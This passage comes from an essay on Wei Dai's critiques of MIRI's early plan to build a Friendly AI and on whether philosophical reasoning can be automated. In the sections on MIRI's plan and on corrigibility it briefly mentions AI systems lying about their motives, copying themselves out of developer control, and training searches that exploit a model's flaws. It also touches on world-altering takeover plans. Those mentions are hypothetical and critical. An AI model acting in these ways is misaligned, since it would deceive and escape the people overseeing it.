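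Dai's plan therefore relied on somebody delaying AI, and he said little about how they would do it. Shulman (2011) described the difficulty in a paper on arms races. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that humanity might choose to restrict or slow AI because of the risk, but Shulman pointed out that a lead in AI might also bring overwhelming military advantage, which would tempt states to pursue even very dangerous research. The Institute itself had little faith in regulation. The computer scientist Hibbard (2003) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Institute was ignoring politics, and quoted its prediction that any rules from Congress would be "completely unworkable". Dai set aside what he called social and public-relations issues, saying that every strategy had similar ones, but his plan depended on them more than most.

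Readers also asked why cleverer people would not race to build AI themselves. Dai thought they would see the danger more clearly, and that Friendly AI would seem less difficult to them relative to unfriendly AI, so they would have less reason to cut corners. If even they could not build a Friendly AI without unacceptable risk, he expected them to realise it and find a less direct way, perhaps by first producing even cleverer people.

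The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the best case against this in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He wrote that most of today's geniuses do not work on AI safety, and in his view they have done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI. The simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed up all research equally, and the world would reach the same disaster sooner. A few thousand geniuses would not end up in charge either, since millions of people are already cleverer than those who run governments and AI companies. Byrnes had some sympathy for selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the science for that does not exist yet, and he saw no reason to expect parents to use it mainly to produce careful truth-seekers.

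Byrnes's prediction is hard to dismiss, because Dai's answer assumes that intelligent people will have good judgement about AI, and the behaviour of the clever people now building it does not support that assumption very well.

### Speeding up the right research

Dai and Byrnes were both arguing about which kinds of progress should come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a principle for this in 2002, called differential technological development: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, and his colleague Anna Salamon extended the principle from technology to research in general. Under their version, differential intellectual progress, research that reduces risk should take priority over research that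 increases it. For AI, this means solving the scientific and philosophical problems of safety before the problems of making AI more powerful.

The order in which safety research and powerful AI are completed matters more than the total amount of progress. Suppose safety research needs another 30 years and powerful AI is 25 years away. A discovery that saves five years on both still leaves safety five years late, while one that saves six years on safety alone gets it finished a year early.

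In a comment under the 2011 post, someone who was very likely Dai applied this idea to the Institute's own research. The commenter asked whether people interested in Friendly AI should avoid "dual use" topics, which help builders of unfriendly AI just as much. One such topic was logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Any AI with limited computing power could use a good answer. Decision theory was dual use to a lesser extent. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, seemed to be "single use", as did metaphilosophy. Researchers could try to work on dual-use topics in secret, but the commenter did not expect the work to stay secret.

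If Dai wrote the comment, he had classed as doubtful part of his own best-known work, on decision theory, the subject on which LessWrong had taken him most seriously. He later wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of his brief posts, that Yudkowsky had passed on several harmful habits to the field. These included racing to build a Friendly AI, and treating metaethics as solved and decision theory as the most important open problem in philosophy. Dai said he had argued against all this, but "perhaps not hard enough", because he had benefited from it.

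Other people in these discussions preferred to work openly at first and in secret later. One of them argued that an open project would develop the theory faster and attract talented mathematicians, and that it was too early for secrecy because there was no theory yet. Dai replied that this assumed there would eventually be a secret project to build the AI, and he doubted that there should be one.

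Metaphilosophy may be somewhat dual use too. An AI that is better at philosophy could also be better at persuading people or working out how to achieve its goals. In 2025 Dai called improving AI's philosophical competence double-edged, though less so than improving its skill at strategy.

More recently, *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), took up the same question. It argues that alignment researchers set out to advance safety faster than capability and did the opposite. In the comments, the writer suspects that conceptual research into the nature of agents favours safety much more than the field's other work does, but he admits that he has yet to close a gap in the argument. One critic pointed out that if a new theory of agents were as powerful as the great theories of physics or economics, it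 would presumably also help people build stronger AI.

A mathematician who was among the first to work on such theories thought they had little connection with current AI systems, and called the subject "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. If he is right, the theory has done little for either safety or capability. Another commenter doubted that anyone had made a strategic mistake, because capability may have been easier to advance, and any publicity about powerful AI would have drawn some people into building it. Dai's distinction between single and dual use still seems sensible, but these replies suggest that it is hard to tell in advance which topics are which.

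### Who checks the team?

Some of the Institute's staff had a reasonable answer to Dai's 2011 argument. They thought it was too early to tell. Even if a Friendly AI project looked too dangerous at the time, more research might show otherwise, so the Institute should investigate properly before going ahead or giving up. Shulman eventually gave Dai a version of this reply.

Dai accepted it up to a point. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), he argued that even the investigation is risky if the investigators are not fully rational. They might overestimate their abilities and so judge the project safer and more feasible than it is. After years of developing the theory, they might be unwilling to waste the work. They might also grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. And if most of the team decided to give up, those who disagreed could leave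 with the dangerous knowledge and start their own projects.

Readers proposed safeguards. One mentioned NASA's software testers, who have a half-hostile relationship with its engineers. Someone who knew cryptography, probably Dai, described how that field chooses standard algorithms. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's, and the rest of the research community joins in. This commenter thought the process would be a good model for Friendly AI but doubted that the builders would have enough people or money for it.

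Another reader compared independent teams to a publisher's two proofreaders. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The first has caught 12 of the second's 15, or 80 per cent. If she caught the same share of all the errors, the total is 20 / 0.8 = 25. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two remain.

But this estimate holds only if the proofreaders miss errors independently. A commenter quoted a 1997 paper by the software researcher Les Hatton, which describes an experiment showing that programmers who work separately still tend to make some of the same mistakes. Hatton nevertheless concluded that several independent versions of a program are safer than one good one. The problem would probably be worse for Friendly AI, because the Institute was recruiting largely from LessWrong, and two teams that had learned philosophy from the same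 posts could easily make the same errors.

Dai took the point further in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), where he suggested judging a team's chances by how earlier attempts to solve philosophical problems had turned out. On that record, a team is very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to a whole range of them. Even a team with an 80 per cent chance of being right on each of ten independent questions would have only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of being right on all ten. When someone offered Bayesian decision theory and the universal prior as encouraging examples of philosophical progress, Dai thought they were warnings, because both had looked very good and then turned out to be incomplete.

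### How the Institute answered

Dai's criticisms reached the Institute. Muehlhauser opened his 2012 series of posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, with Dai's question about which way to nudge the future. He planned to discuss how suddenly AI would take off, whether the world could be made stable enough for slow work on Friendly AI, and how valuable strategy work was compared with direct research. The series soon stalled. He said he had other priorities, and that much of the background material he needed had not been written down.

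Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, also quoted Dai in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. Dai then argued that there is a limit to how confident a small group working in secret with limited time can become that its design is correct, however rational its members are. He could not say how to calculate the limit, and thought that this alone might take a team several years.

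The Institute did change, but mostly by moving towards more technical research. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* lists steps already under way, including turning the Institute's rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and planning an endowment to pay core researchers. In 2013 the Institute became MIRI and concentrated on mathematical research.

Dai and Muehlhauser argued about this at length in 2013, in the comments on the "sane enough" post. Muehlhauser said that MIRI was still years away from recruiting a team that could try to build a Friendly AI, and that he was less sure than Yudkowsky that it should ever try. He thought that working on the problem would show how hard it was and which parts were dangerous to publish. He also thought that philosophy goes better inside a science than outside it, and that a small non-profit was unlikely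 to speed up AI much.

Dai was more worried about the people MIRI would attract. They might come to work on a safety problem, find it interesting for its own sake, and keep working on it after it turned out to be useful for building AI in general. They would publish papers that attracted more people. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous. He also thought that every safeguard readers had suggested would at least double the cost of a Friendly AI project, and so put it further behind its less careful rivals.

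Muehlhauser asked whether Dai would at least prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort in it to one with 40. Dai said this was not clear. An AI with random goals might fill the universe with paperclips, but an almost Friendly AI might have slightly wrong goals about people, which could lead it to create suffering deliberately. Muehlhauser called this a good point and said he had been persuaded of it before, but he still thought research on Friendly AI was the best way to find out how large the danger was.

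Dai and Muehlhauser agreed more about the shortage of written work on strategy. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had probably thought of most of Dai's points already, but that many of their arguments had gone unwritten for five years or more. Dai found this "crazy", since it meant that only two or three people might have thought deeply about the most important decision humanity would make. Muehlhauser had tried paying people to interview them and write up notes, mostly without success.

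Yudkowsky was more determined than his director. In an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and others (Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*), he said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem on its own and that he did not expect this to change. He summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it".

According to one participant in the 2025 discussion, MIRI switched around 2016 from aiming for a Friendly AI that would look after the whole future to aiming for a more limited AI that would stabilise the world while people worked on the remaining problems. After several years of mostly confidential research it gave up on that too, and it now campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says a programme of intelligence amplification might follow. This is close to what Dai proposed in 2011, but MIRI seems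 to have reached this position mainly because the technical problem proved too hard.

### Was the plan bad from the start?

In 2025 Dai argued that people could have seen that MIRI's plan was bad without knowing how hard the technical problem would be. Yudkowsky was relying on his own controversial metaethics, and the plan would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted them with that power. The plan also encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race to build AI, which made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

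Dai's remaining criticism was that a small team could never be confident it had found every illegible problem. He uses this term for safety problems that decision-makers do not recognise or understand, and which therefore do not hold up deployment. A cautious team would never switch the AI on, making the project pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless. Dai again drew on cryptography, where researchers have found that security proofs published years earlier rested on a false assumption. Those systems were much simpler than an AI, and anyone could inspect them.

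Byrnes defended MIRI, although he called about a quarter of what he wrote devil's advocacy. He distinguished trying to build a Friendly AI from telling the world about superintelligence. Telling the world may well have hastened the race, but in 2004 Dai had himself recommended publicising the dangers. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail and did not see it as a competitor. He considered the other faults real but unavoidable, because any project that builds a superintelligence, even a large international one, will probably rely on doubtful metaethics, overlook hidden problems and give a few people enormous power. A bad plan can still be the best one available, so Dai needed to compare MIRI's plan with an alternative. Dai's alternative was still the one from 2011, which Byrnes thought would not help.

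Habryka questioned whether MIRI had planned to build such an AI by itself. In about a decade of regular contact with its researchers, he had mostly seen them doing technical work, building a public research field and trying to improve the judgement of people who would make the important decisions. Dai had first described the plan as building an AI "to take over the world", and changed this to "world-altering" after the discussion. But the records from 2013 support Dai on the main point, at least about Yudkowsky's own intentions.

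*What just happened* added that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand what agents are, rather than to spend a fortune on powerful systems that nobody understood, and when MIRI could not complete that step, it did not go on to the dangerous ones. *What just happened* credits the plan's design for this, but Dai thinks MIRI was lucky. He wrote that if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked instead of falling far short, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

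*The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) proposes that humanity repair its own flaws before building such powerful technology. In it, Dai names early MIRI as an example of people who tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. His other example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and lost its customers' money, after its founder had promised to give away most of his fortune. The comparison is harsh, because MIRI never ran a dangerous AI.

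Dai's charge seems fair on philosophy, since by his account Yudkowsky treated metaethics as solved and was prepared to work out the rest himself. It is weaker on strategy, because Yudkowsky admitted in print in 2008 that enhancing people might turn out to be the better plan, and MIRI eventually abandoned its own plan. But MIRI never had a design that looked finished, so we don't know whether it would have been cautious in the situation that worried Dai.

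## Can the method of philosophy be described well enough to give it to a machine?

In 2013 Dai thought the most promising way to build a philosophically able AI was to write down what philosophers do as an algorithm, but he saw no clear hints about where to begin. His February 2019 LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives several overlapping descriptions of philosophy and a rough model of how people reason when they do it. The post was his fullest answer to critics who had complained in 2010 that he never said what he meant by "philosophy".

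### Confusing questions and unfamiliar situations

Dai begins with the idea that people do philosophy when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no established method. We can use this to recognize when someone is doing philosophy, but it doesn't explain what they are doing, so Dai then asks why some questions have no method.

Dai drew his answer from the machine-learning idea of distributional shift, a change that puts a learner, human or machine, in situations unlike those it learned from. If developers train a program to tell cats from dogs and then show it a fox, the program will still answer "cat" or "dog", perhaps with great confidence. Dai wrote that machine-learning systems in such cases extrapolate "in an essentially random way". People sometimes notice that a case is unlike anything they know, and feel confused instead of applying their usual habits.

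Dai's main example is the old LessWrong puzzle of whether it is worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Ordinary moral judgement developed among small numbers of people and gives no clear guidance here. Another example is whether people should extend moral concern to learning algorithms. Dai thought philosophical reasoning might let people handle such cases in a principled way, where a machine would only guess.

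One commenter thought the feeling of confusion was easy to explain. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times and then lands tails. A Bayesian agent that was nearly certain the coin always lands heads becomes less certain, so it makes sense for it to explore more and rely less on what it has learned. If that is all confusion is, engineers could presumably build it in. But the agent is surprised by a fact, and it already had a hypothesis that allowed for tails. In the dust-speck puzzle, people know all the relevant facts and still do not know how to weigh them.

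### A slow method for finding faster ones

Dai suggested that philosophy may be a completely general way of solving problems, since there seems to be no reason to think otherwise. But it is very slow. A person can spend a lifetime on a philosophical problem and still have little reason to be confident in the answer, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years. This slowness would explain why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people even though they have a general way of handling such situations.

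Because philosophy is slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. People once used philosophy to study nature directly, and later used it to work out how science should proceed. They also used it to develop logic, which helps with mathematical problems, and decision theory, which helps with choices. Metaphilosophy would similarly use philosophy to find faster ways of solving philosophical problems.

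A commenter objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out manageable pieces for other disciplines, but terrible at finding answers. Someone else replied that physics is just a part of philosophy that people have marked off with certain assumptions, so its answers count as philosophy's answers. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for automation because a machine that was only good at dividing up questions would leave the answers to other disciplines, and no established science is ready to take over ethics.

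Another commenter asked why the more abstract problem should be easier. Nobody would expect much from someone who could not understand mathematics and proposed to work on metamathematics instead. A related comment argued that automating a task can be harder than doing it. People could walk long before they could program a robot to walk, and they could add long before anyone could specify an algorithm for addition. On this view, philosophers will first have to solve many ordinary philosophical problems. They might then notice that a few techniques produced many of the solutions, and find reasons to trust these techniques on new problems.

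Dai answered that humans can already "walk", because they do philosophy, though very slowly. He also thought that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, programmers could give an AI a good decision theory and have it solve a complicated decision problem that they did not understand themselves. That is true, but the example is awkward for him because, by his own account in 2010, people studied particular gambles before they arrived at a general theory, as his critic would expect.

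The disagreement was not large, since Dai said in the thread that he did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before somebody built a highly capable AI. He saw working on it as a small chance of a large benefit. He also thought someone had to try "if only to generate evidence that it really is a hard problem", because otherwise he did not know how to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress.

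### Debate without a last round

Dai also compared philosophy to an endless debate, in which people propose ideas, raise objections, answer them, and object to the answers. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute. It is hard to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but one multiplication is enough to check that 89 and 97 are correct. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are easy to check NP problems, however hard the solutions are to find. Dai thought mathematics was like this, although mathematicians may need another round or two of debate to find and repair flaws in a proof.

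A mathematical claim therefore has a simple form:

There is a proof that passes the check.

A philosophical claim seems to need a longer one:

There is an argument for which every objection has a reply, every further objection to that reply has a further reply, and so on.

Each additional alternation between "there is" and "for every" appears to make a problem harder in general, and computer scientists rank some problems by how many alternations they need. Dai suspected that no fixed number of rounds of argument would be enough for every philosophical problem. If he is right, the endless arguing that people complain about in philosophy is something the subject requires. This would also be a problem for debate, an AI safety method in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, because the judge has to stop them at some point.

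One commenter explained the difference between mathematics and philosophy by saying that every mathematical proof has to break down into a small set of steps that everyone accepts and a reader can check quickly, while somebody may always think of a new reason to reject a step in a philosophical argument. The commenter left open whether philosophy rests on undiscovered axioms, in which case it would eventually become mathematics.

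Dai also argued that if philosophy can solve any problem in a very large class, it must be at least as complex as the hardest of them. Another commenter disagreed, saying that philosophy's job is to work out how to solve problems, not to solve each one. This seems right, and it follows from Dai's own account. Philosophers helped to develop the scientific method without having to make every scientific discovery. But the objection doesn't affect Dai's point about rounds of argument, since philosophers also disagree about methods.

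### A machine that may revise its answer

Dai found a model for this kind of open-ended inquiry in theoretical computer science. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Traditionally, its answer counts only once it has stopped. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a general Turing machine, which may run forever and edit its earlier output. It solves a problem if it changes its output only a finite number of times and the output that remains is correct.

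In Schmidhuber's definition, the output converges to an answer *x* if, for every number *n*, there is some time after which the first *n* symbols always match those of *x*. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to work out when that time is, and for some problems no program can.

For example, suppose someone has five computer programs and wants to know whether the number that will eventually stop is odd. A general Turing machine can run all five side by side. It starts with the answer "no", because zero is even, and switches its answer each time a program stops.

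| Step | Event | Current answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All five programs start | No |
| 12 | Program 2 stops | Yes |
| 5,000 | Program 5 stops | No |
| 3 million | Program 1 stops | Yes |
| 1 trillion | Programs 3 and 4 are still running | Yes |

If programs 3 and 4 both run forever, "yes" is correct and the machine reached it at step 3 million. If exactly one of them stops, the correct answer is "no" and the machine has not written it yet. The machine is certain to settle on the right answer, because it can change its answer at most five times. But an observer has no general way to tell whether it has settled, even after another trillion steps without a change, because that would require solving the halting problem.

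Dai thought philosophy was a lot like this, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive and never really know when they have reached the correct answer. A commenter gave the example of knowledge, which philosophers had supposedly defined as justified true belief for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. That probably exaggerates how much they agreed, but the counterexamples are simple enough for anyone to have found earlier. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say he doesn't know what time it is.

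The comparison assumes that philosophy would eventually settle. The five-program machine must settle, but some other programs for a general Turing machine keep changing their output forever. Schmidhuber proved that no general Turing machine can determine in every case whether a given program will settle, even if the machine may keep revising its answer. So the model gives no reason to expect philosophers to converge, even with unlimited time. They might keep changing their minds, or reach different answers depending on which arguments they heard first.

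### Why training might not capture philosophy

Dai wrote that if a general Turing machine were the only way to solve some important problems, its owner would try to work out how it functions and build copies. If that were impossible, the owner would put layers of protection around it. For human philosophy, protection could mean coordinating globally to stop technological progress, or building AIs that take their ultimate goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment.

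The alternative is to train a machine to imitate the observable behaviour of human philosophers. Dai thought this could be very hard or impossible, because philosophers may have internal states that nobody can observe. He also argued that without understanding how philosophy works, nobody could tell whether the imitation would eventually reach the same answers as the philosophers.

He made this more concrete by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts:

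- A proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- B evaluates the ones that already exist.
- C uses past arguments to update a hidden state, which changes how the person does A and B.

Dai thought it might not be too difficult to train a model to do B. Developers could then have a computer search for the arguments that the model rated highest. He gave this some chance of working well. But the search might find arguments that exploit the model's mistakes instead of good ones, and he did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C would avoid disaster. Both seemed very hard to learn, A because there are few examples and C because nobody can see the hidden state.

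Gettier's counterexamples show what C might involve. After reading his paper, philosophers could look for cases of lucky success in other theories, and they had reason to be more suspicious of neat definitions. The three-page paper contains only the counterexamples. A machine could learn the argument from it, but could learn how readers changed only indirectly, from what they wrote later.

Dai wrote this when language models struggled to keep an argument coherent for a page. Developers now also train models to reason: a model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and training strengthens whatever patterns led to correct answers. As it writes, the model proposes ideas, rejects some, and lets what it has written affect what it tries next, which looks like a rough version of A, B and C together. It does not need to copy anyone's hidden state, because it can develop its own. So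 Dai's claim that A and C are almost out of reach for machine learning looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

His other difficulty largely remains. Training on reasoning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In philosophy, developers could reward arguments that human judges or other models find convincing, but that brings back the problem of a search that exploits the mistakes in B. They could instead hope that good habits carry over from mathematics. These habits may carry over to some extent, but developers would need separate tests to find out. A model with its own hidden state might also settle on different answers from those people would have reached.

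### Checking models against each other

One commenter on the 2019 post suggested that researchers could build a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning without needing to be sure they had solved metaphilosophy. They could compare the models with each other, with examples of human reasoning kept out of the training data, and with groups of people who reasoned under protected conditions. If the models continued to agree with each other as they improved, and also agreed with the people, that would be a reason to trust them.

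It would be enough if one model's answer seemed acceptable to the others, and not disastrous, even if their own answers differed. The commenter was optimistic that this would produce something good fairly early, but admitted that the optimism was not well justified and might be wishful.

Dai thought this could work but was much riskier than two alternatives. One was to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. The other was to put some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe, productive environment, with no time pressure and the freedom to delegate to other reasoning processes. Researchers comparing models, he said, can easily miss an error they did not know to test for. All the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without anyone noticing, because nobody had yet realised that those problems existed.

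The proofreaders' estimate of how many errors remain depended on their missing errors independently. Models that learned from the same human writing probably would not miss errors independently, so Dai's objection is serious. But it also applies to his group of philosophers, who could not test for a class of problems they had never thought of. Their advantage is that they would have time to discover it before anyone acted on their conclusions. If so, the lack of time pressure protects them more than any superior method does, and people could check a series of models under the same conditions.

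### Williamson's case that philosophy is an ordinary science

Dai assumes that philosophy is unusually hard to automate because its method differs from those of other subjects. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers exaggerate this difference. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he argues that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. Its methods are not mainly experimental, though it can use experimental results. Like research on the foundations of mathematics, it relies on deduction and on abduction, which means choosing the theory that best explains the facts in question.

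Timothy Williamson told Filosofisk supplement, in *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, that it would not be completely wrong to call philosophy a very old but still very immature science. He also compares it to theoretical physics, where nobody expects the theorists to run experiments. This view would explain some of philosophy's slow progress without assuming that philosophy has a mysterious method of its own.

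Williamson also has a modest idea of progress. *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2019) describes how most natural scientists study messy, complicated systems and make progress by building better simplified models of them, rather than by discovering laws that hold without exception, as in the popular picture of science. He thinks philosophers can do this too, and that Rudolf Carnap did so successfully. The expected utility maximizer could count as such a model. Nobody is exactly like it, but it implies definite answers that people can compare with their judgements, which is how Dai found its flaws.

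He is not worried by the lack of a definition either. As Williamson notes in *What Philosophy Is*, "philosophy" has no generally accepted definition, but neither does "mathematics". Mathematicians have done very well without one, and so have the developers who train AI systems to do mathematics. This is a good reply to those who thought Dai had to define philosophy before anyone could automate it.

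*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, considers what Williamson's view of philosophy would imply for AI. Williamson holds that philosophers use much the same methods as scientists. If so, an AI that can use scientific methods should also be able to do philosophy. He also holds that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, some great and some mediocre, and does not depend on occasional visionaries. In that case, developers could run many copies of an AI on different parts of a problem at the same time. The post's writer wanted the argument to be considered but thought Dai was more likely to be right.

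A response to Williamson by the logician Greg Restall gives a further reason for doubt. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (Restall, 2025) summarises Williamson's advice as preferring precision to profundity, using formal models that make testable predictions, and accepting constraints from other disciplines. Restall finds much to appreciate in this advice, but he argues that some of Williamson's startling conclusions, including that everything that exists exists necessarily, depend on Williamson's unusual views about logic and meaning. With a more orthodox view of logic, the same tools lead to different conclusions. An AI that followed Williamson's method would still need to start with the right logic, and philosophers disagree about which one that is.

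### Formal theories and visible mistakes

Dai replied to the 2026 post by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior, gives a formal account of science. Both accounts are "very far from perfect", but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Dai thinks that a better understanding of mathematics and science has allowed people to formalise them, make faster progress in them, and improve AI's abilities in them.

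This is a fair challenge, but logic has had much more practical use than Solomonoff induction. Logic has helped automate mathematics because it lets a computer check a proof line by line, whereas no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Scientists made rapid progress for centuries before anyone thought of it, and developers have improved AI's scientific abilities mainly with data and feedback.

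Some of the difference is also inevitable. As a commenter noted in 2010, questions stop counting as philosophy once they have definite answers, so the questions that remain will always look informal. Dai can reply that nobody has formalised the general skill of making confusing questions precise.

Williamson's own comparisons suggest another reply. In his lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Is Philosophy a Science?*, he likens philosophy to history as well as to mathematics. History has no formal theory comparable to set theory, yet historians agree about a great deal because they can use documents and ruins to show that somebody is wrong. So the lack of a formal theory cannot be the whole reason philosophy is hard.

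A commenter on the 2026 post came closer to the reason, suggesting that philosophers can easily get stuck on wrong answers because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics, and because a wrong answer about a hypothetical case goes uncorrected when nobody can test it. The commenter's example was Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. The commenter had met someone who admitted that people who take one box end up richer but still argued for taking both.

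Another reader replied that this did not refute the case for taking both boxes. Some of its defenders believe that a perfectly predictable choice is not a free one, so they ignore the possibility of perfect prediction and take the extra $1,000. The exchange supports the commenter's general point more than it supports the commenter's answer to the problem. No experiment with boxes could settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what to do even though they agree about the money.

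If this is the main difficulty, Williamson may be right that philosophers and scientists reason in similar ways, while Dai is right that automation will work less well for philosophy. Thousands of AI copies working in parallel can correct each other's mistakes if those mistakes become visible, but otherwise they may just add to the literature.

### Ruthenis's attempt at a definition

Thane Ruthenis tried to supply the missing formal theory in an essay for AI Impacts that won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. He proposed that the central skill in philosophy is finding an ontology, by which he means a set of concepts that divides some part of reality into pieces people can study separately. Chemistry, for example, became a science once its practitioners had concepts such as atoms, molecules and reactions, which a chemist can use without knowing any economics.

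A good ontology has to work for the whole domain. Phlogiston theory explained burning as the release of a substance, but some materials got lighter when they burned and metals got heavier. Its defenders had to give phlogiston positive mass in some cases and negative mass in others. They adjusted the theory to fit each result and almost never predicted one.

Ruthenis took his mathematics from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a proposed high-level description of it. H is a good description if the detailed facts become roughly independent once H is known:

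P(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H).

Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin at random and tosses it twice. The chance that the second toss will be heads is 3/4 before any toss and 5/6 after the first comes up heads, so the tosses carry information about each other. But if you already know which coin it is, the result of the first toss doesn't change the chance of heads on the second, which is 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for the other. "Which coin it is" is therefore a good H in this example. Similarly, the speed and material of a spinning gear account for almost everything its parts have in common.

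Ruthenis uses this to separate two kinds of thinking. Someone who already has H can reason from it to the details or back, as an engineer does when turning a nuclear reactor's specification into instructions for manufacturers. He does not count this as philosophical, even when it is very difficult. Philosophical reasoning means finding H when nobody has it yet. He thinks physicists and AI researchers also do this when they lack the right concepts, and that philosophy as a discipline does it for reality as a whole.

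The definition explains why solved problems leave philosophy, since a good H lets specialists study a subject without thinking about everything else. It also gives researchers a way to test a proposed set of concepts, which Dai's description of philosophy as answering confusing questions does not. But Ruthenis says little about how to find H. He suspects that people try many divisions half at random and have some unknown way of narrowing the search. He says it is an open question how to choose the facts in L in the first place.

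The definition fits some philosophical problems badly. In counterfactual mugging, everyone can agree on the probabilities and on which facts depend on which, and still disagree about whether to pay the $100. A similar problem arises in ethics. Ruthenis would start from people's moral reactions and look for the general values behind them, but he accepts that someone has to decide which reactions to leave out, such as violent impulses. He treats this as a choice about what data to put in L. But many of the hardest disputes in ethics are about which reactions to count, and the formula doesn't specify that.

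Ruthenis also argues that any artificial general intelligence would become a competent philosopher, because new concepts make planning and prediction easier. Dai had considered a similar idea in 2010, that almost any mind can do philosophy. But Ruthenis defines a general intelligence as a system that can discover new abstractions, so his definition already contains part of his conclusion. He claimed in 2024 that language models lack this ability, and they have improved greatly since. If they can now find useful concepts in physics or biology, that would be evidence that they can do the kind of philosophy his formula describes well. It would be much weaker evidence of good judgement in ethics or decision theory, where Dai expected the worst mistakes.

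## Could an AI that follows human wishes leave philosophy to humans?

An AI might not need much philosophical ability if it never had to settle a philosophical question. It could do what people ask, leave such questions to them, and give them as long as they need to answer. Many alignment researchers hope for something like this, and that hope is their main disagreement with Dai.

### The case for waiting

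Paul Christiano did much to develop the idea. In 2017 he described a corrigible AI, one that lets humans correct it and helps them stay in charge. It would keep its users informed, help them find out whether they had built the right AI, and keep their resources safe and under their control. A year later he proposed a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is aligned in this sense, though not very competent.

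An AI can meet this definition without knowing the true theory of ethics, because it can ask when it is unsure. Christiano also expected small errors to shrink, because an AI that is roughly corrigible will help its users make it more corrigible. He later argued for separating people's deliberation from the competition between them, so that nobody would have to rush their thinking to keep up.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives further reasons for patience in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He agrees that a good future probably depends on right answers about consciousness, moral status and decision theory. But he thinks people don't need those answers now, or even confidence about how they would find them. They have to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, which he thinks has always been humanity's situation.

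He also points out that the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing people, lying about its motives or copying itself out of its developer's control, are easy to recognise as wrong without subtle philosophy. Many other mistakes are survivable, since people often get everyday ethical questions wrong without catastrophic results. Borderline cases may matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life might not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make this doubtful also make the pattern less like the living things that person cares about.

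Earlier alignment writers had worried that any concept in an AI's goals would break down in edge cases. Yudkowsky argued that people could not even build an AI that maximizes paperclips, because it would end up making odd objects that it counted as paperclips but people did not. Carlsmith replies that an AI doesn't have to maximize the concepts it uses. An AI that just avoids lying needs a much less precise concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

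If all this is right, Dai's first premise from 2010 is false. People could build a safe AI without solving either philosophy or metaphilosophy.

### Five routes to a good future

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, treated this plan as one of five ways in which AI could turn out well:

1. People solve the important philosophical problems and program in the answers.
2. People understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into the AI.
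3. The AI learns philosophy from humans or consults simulated ones.
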